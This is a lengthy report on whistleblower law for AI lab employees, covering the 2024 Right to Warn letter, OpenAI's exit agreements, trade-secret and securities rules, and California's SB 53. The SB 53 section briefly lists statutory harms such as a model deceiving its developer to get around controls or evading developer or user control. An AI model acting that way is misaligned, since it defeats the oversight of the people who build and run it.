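Kokotajlo helped to organise an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared on 4 June 2024. It asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
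3. They would support open criticism and let current and former employees raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed.

Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee to sign by name. Prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

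OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate and already had ways for employees to express concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. These channels met only part of the second principle, which also called for a way to reach regulators and independent experts and for anonymity that employees could verify.

The fourth principle is the most contentious. A company could reasonably object that it lets a single employee decide whether the other processes have failed, and that confidential details about a dangerous model might help competitors or criminals. The signatories accepted part of this objection, agreeing that employees should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. But the letter created no legal rights, so a company that rejected the principle could still sue an employee for breach of confidence.

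### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that became public in July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements broke the SEC's rule against impeding reports to the agency. They asked the SEC, which regulates US investment markets, to review all of OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements and fine the company for each improper one. They also sent the complaint to Senator Chuck Grassley, who later introduced a federal AI whistleblower bill.

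The complaint covered employment and severance agreements as well as exit papers, so readers can only partly check its allegations against the release that Vox published.

| Allegation | The published 2024 release |
|---|---|
| The non-disparagement clause had no exception for reporting securities violations to the Commission | Partly supported: the clause had no such exception, but another paragraph allowed employees to give information to agency investigations |
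| Employees needed the company's consent to give confidential information to federal authorities | Unclear: the confidentiality paragraph required written consent for any disclosure, but the exception for agency investigations may override it |
| Employees had to give up the financial awards available to whistleblowers | Unclear: employees waived money from claims that an agency pursued for them, but the Commission pays its awards from a government fund |

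An employee with seven days to sign might reasonably have concluded that reporting to the Commission was risky or pointless, even if a lawyer could read the release in OpenAI's favour on all three points. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy safeguarded the right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The Commission has not publicly announced an outcome.

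### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, in April 2024. The team studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He gave his account in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, released the same day as the open letter.

By that account, Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with some board members, and the company formally warned him for it. OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking, citing a document on preparing for artificial general intelligence that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He says that he had removed anything sensitive and that colleagues often shared such documents. He also says OpenAI told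 him the security memo was why it dismissed him instead of warning him again. In November 2023 he had declined to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign after it removed Altman, and he suggests that this also counted against him.

OpenAI has said the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal. It also disputes his description of its security, and says it dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

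Both sides agree that he raised security concerns, but they disagree about why OpenAI dismissed him, and no court has tested either account. Under the 1989 Act, if a federal employee showed that such a memo was a protected disclosure and contributed to the dismissal, the burden of proof would shift to the employer.

### The labs' own whistleblowing policies

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. The policy sets out internal reporting channels, including the anonymous hotline, and prohibits retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith. It also confirms that employees may make protected disclosures to government agencies.

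In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses, and that some agreements had not made clear whether people could mention the clause. He said Anthropic was removing the clauses and would not enforce old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. There is no public evidence that Anthropic threatened to take back vested equity.

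That October, Anthropic added commitments to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published framework for managing the risks of its models. It promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. The second promise would have prevented the kind of secrecy that protected OpenAI's practice. Anthropic also promised to let staff report breaches of the framework anonymously and to have a way to pass those reports to its board.

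The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, reviewed seven companies for its AI Safety Index in July 2025. It found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and noted that OpenAI did so only after the press exposed its exit terms. Anthropic has since published its policy too. When a policy is public, outsiders can check whom it covers and who investigates a report, and employees can read the terms before they need them.

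A good internal policy could help the engineer with the missing test result more than many statutes would. It can cover a lawful but dangerous omission, and the people who receive the report may have the power to stop the model's deployment that day. An anonymous hotline is less useful if only three people saw the original data, because managers could easily guess who made the report. But the company writes the policy, investigates complaints under it and can change it. If managers retaliated, the engineer would have to seek reinstatement or back pay under employment law.

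## How far does general employment law protect AI lab staff?

An AI lab in the United States can usually dismiss an engineer for raising a safety concern. Most private employment there is at will, so either side may end it at any time for any reason that no law or contract forbids. Lab staff have to rely on exceptions to this rule, and legislatures and courts created nearly all of them with other industries in mind.

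One exception is that California's courts let employees sue over a dismissal that violates a fundamental public policy expressed in a constitution, statute or regulation. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), an inspector at an aircraft parts manufacturer claimed the company had dismissed him for objecting when it shipped parts that had failed inspection. The state's Supreme Court let his claim proceed because federal aircraft safety regulations expressed a public policy. The engineer with the missing test result has a very similar complaint, but no comparable body of federal regulations covers AI models.

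### Dismissal, equity and lawsuits

A dismissed employee normally loses unvested equity and may be unable to sell the rest straight away. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, most existing shareholders had to wait up to 180 days to sell, although employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings immediately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). An employee with $2 million in shares could raise $200,000 on the first day but might wait six months to sell the rest. After that, employees can sell vested shares on the exchange, so a listed lab cannot put pressure on them by deciding who may take part in occasional share sales, as OpenAI could in 2024.

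The lab can also sue an employee who reveals confidential information, for breach of contract if the employee signed an NDA that covers it. If the information is a trade secret, the lab can also sue in federal court under the U.S. *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016*. A trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that is valuable because people who could profit from it do not know it. The design of a biological weapons test for AI models would probably qualify, but the mere fact that a model failed the test might not. An NDA could still cover that fact.

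Under the Act, an employee misappropriates a trade secret by disclosing it without consent while knowing of a duty to keep it secret. Almost anyone who has signed a lab's NDA has such a duty. A court can forbid further disclosure and award damages for the lab's loss, or up to three times that loss if the employee acted wilfully and maliciously, not counting legal fees. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can send federal officers to seize material such as a laptop before the employee has had a chance to respond. A hearing normally follows within seven days. The judge cannot stop the employee from taking a job at another company.

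Few technology workers have publicly risked liability for breaking an NDA. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes Christopher Wylie as among the first to do so. In 2018, he revealed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had exploited Facebook users' data, and his disclosures led to several federal inquiries.

### When revealing a trade secret is a crime

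The statutory maximum prison sentence for stealing a trade secret can be as long as the one for leaking national defense information. Title 18 of the U.S. Code sets a maximum of 10 years for ordinary trade-secret theft (section 1832) and 15 years for economic espionage (section 1831).

A whistleblower is much less likely to commit ordinary trade-secret theft than to violate the Espionage Act. To convict someone of trade-secret theft, prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. An engineer who sends the failed test result to a regulator, or even to a newspaper, to stop a dangerous deployment does not have that purpose, though one who also takes the test software to a rival lab might. In an Espionage Act trial, the jury may never hear the defendant's reasons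 for the disclosure.

Section 1831 poses a greater risk to an engineer who wants to warn officials abroad. It punishes anyone who knowingly sends or copies a trade secret without authorisation, knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, even if the benefit is not economic. Congress had spies in mind, but an engineer who sent a lab's secret test methods to a government body in London would still risk prosecution. A confidential report of lawbreaking to a US official would avoid that risk.

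### California Labor Code section 1102.5

California's general whistleblower statute is the most useful protection for staff who report lawbreaking. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), forbids retaliation against employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the information they report discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. Employees may report to a government or law enforcement agency, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The section also covers testimony to a public body conducting an inquiry, but it does not list the press as a recipient.

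Several details suit AI labs well:

- The section applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, so it covers a full-time safety tester.
- It protects an employee who refuses to take part in illegal conduct, such as signing a report that unlawfully omits a failed test.
- It forbids retaliation against someone who the employer thinks may be about to make a report.
- It can apply to a lab that uses workers supplied by another company, which matters because labs hire outside testers.

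The engineer could also complain to the managers who left the result out. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023), a bartender complained to a nightclub's owner about unpaid wages, and the owner fired her and threatened to report her to immigration authorities. The California Supreme Court held that an employee can "disclose" a violation to someone who already knows about it.

The burden of proof favours the employee. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) explains that in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the same court confirmed that a separate section of the Labor Code governs these claims. That section shifts the burden to the employer in nearly the same way as the 1989 Act and sets the same demanding standard of clear and convincing evidence. A successful employee can recover damages, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000. The penalty is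 small compared with the equity at stake, so a claim for the employee's lost shares poses a greater risk to a lab.

The statute's weakness is that it does not apply to employers' actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secret information. *Who is a “Whistleblower”?*, a guide from California's utilities regulator, reads this exception broadly and warns that state law does not protect private employees' disclosures that reveal a trade secret. An internal report should rarely cause difficulty, because a manager who is entitled to see the result can receive it without a breach of confidence. If the engineer goes to a state agency, they would be safer starting with the fact that the result exists, what rule required its inclusion, and who removed it. The agency could then demand the technical data from the lab.

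### Giving a trade secret to the government

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act partly solves the trade-secret problem by giving whistleblowers immunity, under a provision based on an amendment by Senators Leahy and Grassley. Nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee can also include a trade secret in a court filing made under seal. The immunity covers contractors and consultants, but does not excuse unauthorized access to files.

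In any agreement with an employee on confidential information, employers must either mention the immunity or refer to a policy that sets out how to report suspected violations. An employer that does neither cannot recover the additional damages or legal fees from that employee. In the example above, the most the lab could win would fall from $3 million plus fees to $1 million.

The immunity does not mention breach of contract or dismissal. An engineer who confidentially gives the test data to the state attorney general could therefore defeat a trade-secret claim and still face a lawsuit over the NDA. Courts are reluctant to enforce confidentiality agreements against people who report crimes to the authorities, but the employee may have to fight the case to learn whether the court will enforce the NDA. Charles Erhart, an auditor at a San Diego bank, took confidential documents to regulators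 in 2015, and the bank sued him for breach of contract, among other claims. In 2017 a federal judge let him argue that public policy protected him, and in 2022 a jury awarded him $1.5 million for retaliation.

The lab could also dismiss the engineer and rely on the trade-secret exception in section 1102.5. The engineer's best reply would be that a disclosure federal law specifically permits cannot violate trade-secret confidentiality, but the California statute does not settle whether that is right.

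Katyal argues that whistleblowing should counterbalance the trade secrecy that keeps outsiders from examining AI systems. Her main concern is discriminatory algorithms, which may well violate civil rights law, so the immunity would suit many of her cases. It is much less suited to a warning about a dangerous but lawful model. An engineer who is unsure whether the omission was illegal can still show the result to a lawyer, since the immunity covers investigating a suspected violation as well as reporting one.

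### Reports about misleading investors

A safety problem can also involve securities law. If a lab tells investors that it never deploys a model that fails its biological weapons test, and then hides a failure, it may have deceived them. Three federal rules could then help the engineer.

| | Rule 21F-17 | Dodd-Frank Act | Sarbanes-Oxley Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | Any, listed or not | Any, listed or not | Mainly companies with publicly registered securities |
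| Subject of the report | A possible securities violation | A possible securities violation | Securities, mail, wire or bank fraud; breaches of SEC rules; other fraud against shareholders |
| Recipient | SEC | SEC, before the retaliation happens | A supervisor or internal investigator, a federal agency, or Congress |
| Enforcement | SEC | Employee, in federal court | Employee, through the Labor Department within 180 days, then in court if it has not decided after another 180 |
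| Result | Usually a fine for the company | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal fees | Reinstatement, back pay, other losses, legal fees |

Rule 21F-17 has the widest reach. It provides that "no person may take any action to impede" someone from talking to SEC staff about a possible violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The National Law Review reports that a federal court in New York rejected an argument that the SEC had exceeded its authority by applying the rule to any "person". The SEC has also used the rule in a case about a company's agreements with its investors, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy technology company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. The National Law Review describes another settled case, in which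 an employer paid separation money only to people who declared that they had filed no complaint with any federal agency.

An OpenAI employee can use this rule even though OpenAI has no listed shares, because companies may not defraud private investors either. But the rule does not entitle fired employees to get their jobs back, and the SEC decides whether to enforce it.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 does give employees their own claim, but only if they report to the SEC before their employer retaliates. The data-centre company Digital Realty dismissed Paul Somers, a vice-president, after he told senior managers about suspected securities violations. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him because he had not contacted the SEC. An engineer who tells only a manager is therefore not protected by the Act, even though a manager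 could probably stop a dangerous deployment sooner than the SEC could. Whistleblowers whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can also receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected.

Sarbanes-Oxley, passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, protects internal reports as well. Google, Meta and Microsoft have been subject to it for years. SpaceX, a "rocket-and-AI company" (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026), became subject to it when it listed in June 2026. Anthropic followed on 19 November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI is still unlisted and has delayed its planned listing to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). Sarbanes-Oxley could therefore protect an engineer at Anthropic who makes an internal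 report about investors, but probably not an engineer at OpenAI who makes the same report.

Sarbanes-Oxley also overrides arbitration clauses that employees signed before the dispute, so an employee can take a claim to a public court. At least two federal appeals courts have held that such clauses still apply to Dodd-Frank retaliation claims, and a lab can often send a claim under section 1102.5 to arbitration too.

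Neither Act treats every safety warning as a report of fraud. The engineer must reasonably believe that the conduct fits one of the categories, and that belief is hard to justify if the lab promised investors nothing about testing. A prospectus may also warn that safety measures can fail. The company's lawyers could cite that warning in its defense, although it does not excuse hiding a failure that has already happened. Wire fraud is a possible alternative, since a lab that lied about a test to win a customer might commit it without deceiving any shareholder.

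### Speaking up as a group

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. Two engineers who jointly complain that a release schedule leaves them too little time for testing have a good claim to its protection. The Act is unlikely to protect an engineer who complains alone about danger to the public.

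However, the Act protects only people's interests as workers. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), two nurses called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, held that they were not protected because their concern was for the residents, not their own working conditions. AI researchers worried about a model's effect on the outside world are in much the same position. They would have a stronger claim to protection if they complained about something that affects their own work, such as an instruction to sign an incomplete report.

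The Act also excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or to effectively recommend such decisions. A researcher with no staff is probably covered, but the head of a testing team probably is not. The Act therefore does not cover many of the people who see results from several tests and could recognise a pattern.

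The Act can also limit exit agreements for the employees it covers. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the Board held that an employer broke the law merely by offering severance agreements with broad secrecy and non-disparagement terms. The Board often changes its position when its majority changes, so it is risky for a departing employee to rely on that decision without advice. Employees cannot sue under the Act themselves. They have six months to file a charge, and the Board's general counsel decides whether to pursue it.

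### Dangers that break no law

In version A of the engineer's case, where a binding rule required the report to include the failed result, these laws offer reasonable protection in California. The engineer can report to a manager or an agency under section 1102.5, and can give an official the data in confidence without trade-secret liability.

In version B, where leaving out the result was lawful, the lab engineer loses most of that protection. Section 1102.5 and the trade-secret immunity both depend on a suspected violation of law, and the securities rules depend on suspected deception of investors or other fraud. Workplace safety law protects complaints about hazards to employees, but a model that helps someone make a biological weapon mainly endangers people outside the lab. The engineer has no general equivalent of the 1989 Act's protection for warnings of danger. Bommasani and colleagues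 note that public employees generally have stronger protection than private ones, even though private companies build most of the leading models.

Section 1102.5 can protect the engineer even if a court later decides that no rule required the result, as long as the engineer had good grounds to think one did. In January 2026, California's SB 53 turned some safety commitments into legal duties, so more conduct can now be illegal. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California’s TFAIA* predicts that retaliation against people who report under that law will also create liability under section 1102.5.

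These rules give employees a reason to describe a danger as a legal violation. A lawyer might advise the engineer to put "this report breaches the following rule" before "this model could help somebody make a biological weapon", because the first sentence is more likely to be protected. The agency that receives the complaint might then assign it to someone who knows the rule but cannot judge the test, and close the case after finding no breach.

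## Whom does California's 2025 frontier AI law protect?

California's SB 53 gives its strongest protection to a small group of AI lab staff whose work concerns the most serious safety incidents. They may report a catastrophic danger even if the lab has broken no law. The law protects other staff only when they report something they reasonably believe is illegal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Its whistleblower rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025).

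Summaries of the law can hide this division. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) in one passage calls the protected group simply "employees". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), gives the new rights to each "covered employee". An engineer who trusted such a summary might report a danger that breaks no law and learn only after losing the job that the new rights did not apply.

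### Which labs and which dangers

The law applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, counted only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. That count is probably out of date, because SpaceX, whose revenue is far above the threshold, bought xAI the following month. The law does not require labs to publish how much computing power they used, so staff may know better than outsiders whether the law applies.

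A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a lab's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
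- evade the control of its developer or user.

Coverage therefore depends on how the harm comes about as well as on its size. The cyberattack branch applies if a model attacks a hospital network on its own, but not if a criminal directs it to, however many patients die. The Institute for Law & AI also points out that hundreds of deaths might not count if they happened at different times and in different ways, because they would not arise from a single incident.

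The engineer's failed biological weapons test fits the first branch. But the definition excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form, so the lab could reply that the model only repeats what is already in textbooks. The engineer would then need a result showing that the model adds to what is publicly available.

The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects that lawful government activity can still kill people, as the atomic tests in Nevada did. Under a separate clause, no part of the law applies where it strictly conflicts with a lab's federal contract.

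### What a covered employee may report

A covered employee is "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or changes or steals them, and this causes death, injury or property damage.
2. A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
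3. A lab loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A covered employee may report the lab if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from its work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, or that it has violated the law's transparency rules.

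Section 1107.1 (printed in full in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, 2025) protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. Covered employees may also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The list does not include the press and has no exception for emergencies, so an evaluator who called a newspaper an hour before a dangerous release would have no protection under this section.

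Some of the permitted recipients are hard to identify. The statute does not define "federal authority", and both Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI doubt that the term clearly includes members of Congress. Luskin also finds it unclear whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the country's, but this matters less because the US Attorney General is a federal authority anyway. A company lawyer is a riskier choice. The lawyer might not be a permitted recipient for a warning about a danger that breaks no law, unless the lawyer has authority over the employee or is also a covered employee.

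### What other employees may report

The law expressly preserves the right of other employees to report violations under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute. What they can safely report therefore depends on what SB 53 requires of their lab. The main duties are these:

| Duty | Who must comply |
|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks | Large frontier developers |
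| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when deploying a new frontier model | Large frontier developers |
| Send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers |
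| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, except in good faith and on reasonable grounds | All frontier developers |

These duties make some dangerous omissions illegal. Suppose a large lab's framework promises that the people who decide on deployment will see every failed biological weapons test. Leaving out the engineer's result would break that promise and so violate state law, which requires the lab to follow its framework. Any employee could report the omission without having to estimate how many people the model might kill.

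However, each lab writes its own framework. SB 53 lists the topics the framework must address but sets no safety standard, so staff have less to report if the framework is vague. A lab may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A lawsuit over another California law could undermine SB 53's disclosure rules if the appeals court rules broadly, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. In December 2025 xAI challenged the law, which requires companies to summarise their training data, arguing that it violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. Without SB 53's disclosure rules, most staff could report far fewer things as illegal. Covered employees could still report catastrophic dangers, because that right does not depend on those rules.

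### Four people who see the same result

Four people at a large lab might learn about the missing test result and want to tell the Attorney General.

| Person | If the omission is lawful but the danger is catastrophic | If the omission violates SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator on the lab's staff | Protected | Protected |
| Product engineer on the lab's staff | Probably not protected | Protected |
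| Independent contractor who tests models | Not protected | Not protected, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee |
| Former evaluator who reports after leaving | Unclear | Unclear |

The safety evaluator has the clearest case, because running the biological weapons test is part of assessing catastrophic risk. Section 1107.1 also lacks the trade-secret exception that weakens section 1102.5, so the evaluator can more safely give the Attorney General technical details. The lab might still sue under federal trade-secret law, whose whistleblower immunity covers only disclosures about suspected violations of law. The evaluator could argue that the suit is itself retaliation, but no court appears to have ruled on this.

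Whether the law protects the product engineer depends on how a court reads "responsible for", so the engineer cannot be certain of protection before making the report. The Institute for Law & AI gives a broad reading that would include anyone with information security duties, since a theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading would include only the safety team, or only the part of it that works on catastrophic risks. An engineer who adds the model to a phone app and happens to see the test result is probably not covered under either reading. One who also builds the filter that blocks questions about weapons has a better argument, because the filter addresses the risk.

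The bill stopped covering contractors in September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that this left auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its faults) without protection. A contractor who works full-time for one lab for years might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. A worker supplied to a lab by a staffing company may have a claim under section 1102.5, but only for reporting illegal conduct.

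The former evaluator has a good claim if the lab dismissed them for a report they made while still employed. It is less clear whether the law covers a report made after they leave, because its definition of a covered employee does not mention former staff. The lab can no longer dismiss the evaluator, but it might sue them or interfere with their shares. By contrast, the urgent-concern procedure for intelligence employees expressly includes former staff.

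### Contracts and the anonymous channel

A lab may not make or enforce a contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. The ban on enforcement should also cover NDAs that employees signed before 2026. The law also forbids new contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting violations of the law under section 1102.5. It does not ban non-disparagement clauses as such, so a clause like the one OpenAI used until 2024 could still forbid employees from criticizing the lab in a newspaper, as long as it left them free to report to the listed recipients.

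SB 53 does not mention threats to cancel vested equity, although cancelling someone's shares because of a protected report would probably count as retaliation. The law also provides that lost equity value is not "damage to or loss of property". That phrase matters in the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, so the clause mainly stops a share-price crash from counting as a billion-dollar catastrophe. In San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Jason Winshell reads the clause as preventing whistleblowers from recovering a fall in the company's share price, but it should not prevent a dismissed employee from claiming lost shares.

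Large developers must also provide an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

The process requires a lab to explain itself but not to remove the danger or delay a release. If deployment is a week away, the first monthly update could come too late. The Institute for Law & AI also notes that nothing explicitly bars a lab from trying to identify the reporter. An employee can use the process in good faith but needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. Someone who correctly used the process to report an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore have no claim under this section if the lab identified and fired them.

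Labs must tell covered employees about their rights, either through a workplace notice or in writing once a year. A lab that sends individual notices has to decide whom it considers covered, so staff who receive one have evidence of their status before they need it.

### Going to court

A covered employee who sues must show that the protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the retaliation. The lab must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. The 1989 Act sets a similar standard for federal employees.

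The employee can also ask a court for a temporary order against retaliation while the case is pending, but must show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would discourage other covered employees from asserting their rights, and the lab cannot suspend an order simply by appealing. An evaluator who returns to work quickly might still be able to check whether anyone has dealt with the danger. An intelligence employee who loses a clearance has no comparable remedy and may wait more than two years for a recommendation that the agency can reject.

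The court may award legal fees to an employee who wins. Luskin criticises the law for not specifying back pay or compensatory and punitive damages, setting no deadline for claims, and letting labs use arbitration. The Institute for Law & AI is less concerned about damages because it expects the Labor Code's existing remedies to apply. SB 53 partly supports this view by letting employees combine its remedies with others under state law. But section 1102.5 requires a suspected violation, so its remedies are least certain to apply to the reports that SB 53 newly protects, such as an evaluator's report of a lawful danger.

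A large developer that violates SB 53's transparency rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that the law leaves the state's existing $10,000 maximum for retaliation unchanged.

### Can the Attorney General stop the danger?

The Attorney General may pass a covered employee's report to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government or another state agency, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. The report is exempt from California's public records law. Officials must also protect hotline callers' identities during the initial review, but SB 53 itself contains no general promise of confidentiality for later stages. The Institute for Law & AI overlooks the initial-review protection when it describes the external channels as having no confidentiality requirement.

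The Attorney General can sue the lab if it has broken the transparency rules. In version B of the engineer's case, where the omission was lawful, the Institute for Law & AI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene, the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear power to make a lab change course, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The lab could still release the model after the evaluator makes a fully protected report.

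### How the protected group shrank

Senator Scott Wiener's original bill of January 2025 contained only a statement of intent. An amendment of 27 February added the whistleblower rules (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025).

| | February 2025 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Protected people | All employees and corporate officers, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks | Employees responsible for critical safety incidents |
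| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50, in a single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Any that met the damage threshold | Only those without meaningful human oversight |
| Reportable misconduct | False or misleading statements about managing the risks | Any violation of the transparency rules |
| Ban on silencing staff | Rules and policies | Rules, policies and contracts |
| Anonymous internal channel | Every developer under the bill | Large frontier developers |

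The enacted law is stronger in some respects, since it has a lower casualty threshold and covers contracts, but it protects fewer people, which is the more important change. Winshell traces much of this narrowing to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. Wiener later told him he could not recall the details, and Wiener's office did not say who had asked for the changes. The Assembly committee lists the removal of contractors among several amendments responding to opponents' concerns.

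### Is the narrow definition justified?

SB 53 lets a covered employee warn about a danger from a foreseeable risk before anyone is hurt, and it requires reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, not proof. Part of the criticism rests on a misreading of these rules. Winshell's comparison of SB 53 with other safety laws shows it as offering no protection before harm occurs. Three of the four critical safety incidents do require harm, but that list determines who is covered and which incidents labs must report, not which dangers employees may warn about. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a transparency group, told Winshell that a whistleblower would need a crystal ball to prove how much damage a fault would cause.

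Rosenberg's underlying worry is sound, because an employee with an early test result may not know whether 20 people or 200 could die. The Institute for Law & AI expects the threshold to discourage reports and notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not meet it. According to Winshell's comparison, federal laws on aviation, cars and railways protect contractors as well as employees and cover dangers well short of a mass-casualty event.

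Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an AI policy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended a narrower definition. He said that protecting too many people would increase the number who might use the law unfairly against companies, and that labs had legitimate concerns about trade secrets. Another argument for relying on specialists is that they are more likely to understand what a failed test means.

The trade-secret concern is weaker because SB 53 protects confidential reports to officials and managers, not disclosures to the press. Extending that protection to product engineers would not entitle anyone to publish a lab's secrets. The need for specialist knowledge is a better reason to assess a report carefully than to leave its author unprotected, particularly when the specialists' managers may have removed the result.

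Industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed a special rule for AI. They argued that illegality is a clear standard for everyone, whereas researchers on new technology often disagree about what counts as a risk. That is a reasonable objection to a vague danger standard. But they also claimed that existing law already covered AI safety, saying that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of public danger. In fact, the Act covers only reports of fraud and securities violations.

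### The first year of cases

No lawsuit under section 1107.1 appears to have become public by mid-November 2026. This reveals little about how many employees have made reports, because the reports are confidential and the Attorney General's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Four advocacy groups, not employees alleging retaliation, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX that month after a series of incidents involving AI agents, according to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

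The closest case is Devin Kim's suit against xAI and SpaceX, filed on 9 June 2026. Kim, an engineer, says he repeatedly warned colleagues and managers that the chatbot Grok might help people make bombs or biological weapons, and also reported that it discriminated against some racial groups. According to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, called AI safety "useless" and dismissed him on 15 September 2025, shortly before a planned presentation of his findings. These are allegations, and Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe* reported that neither company had commented.

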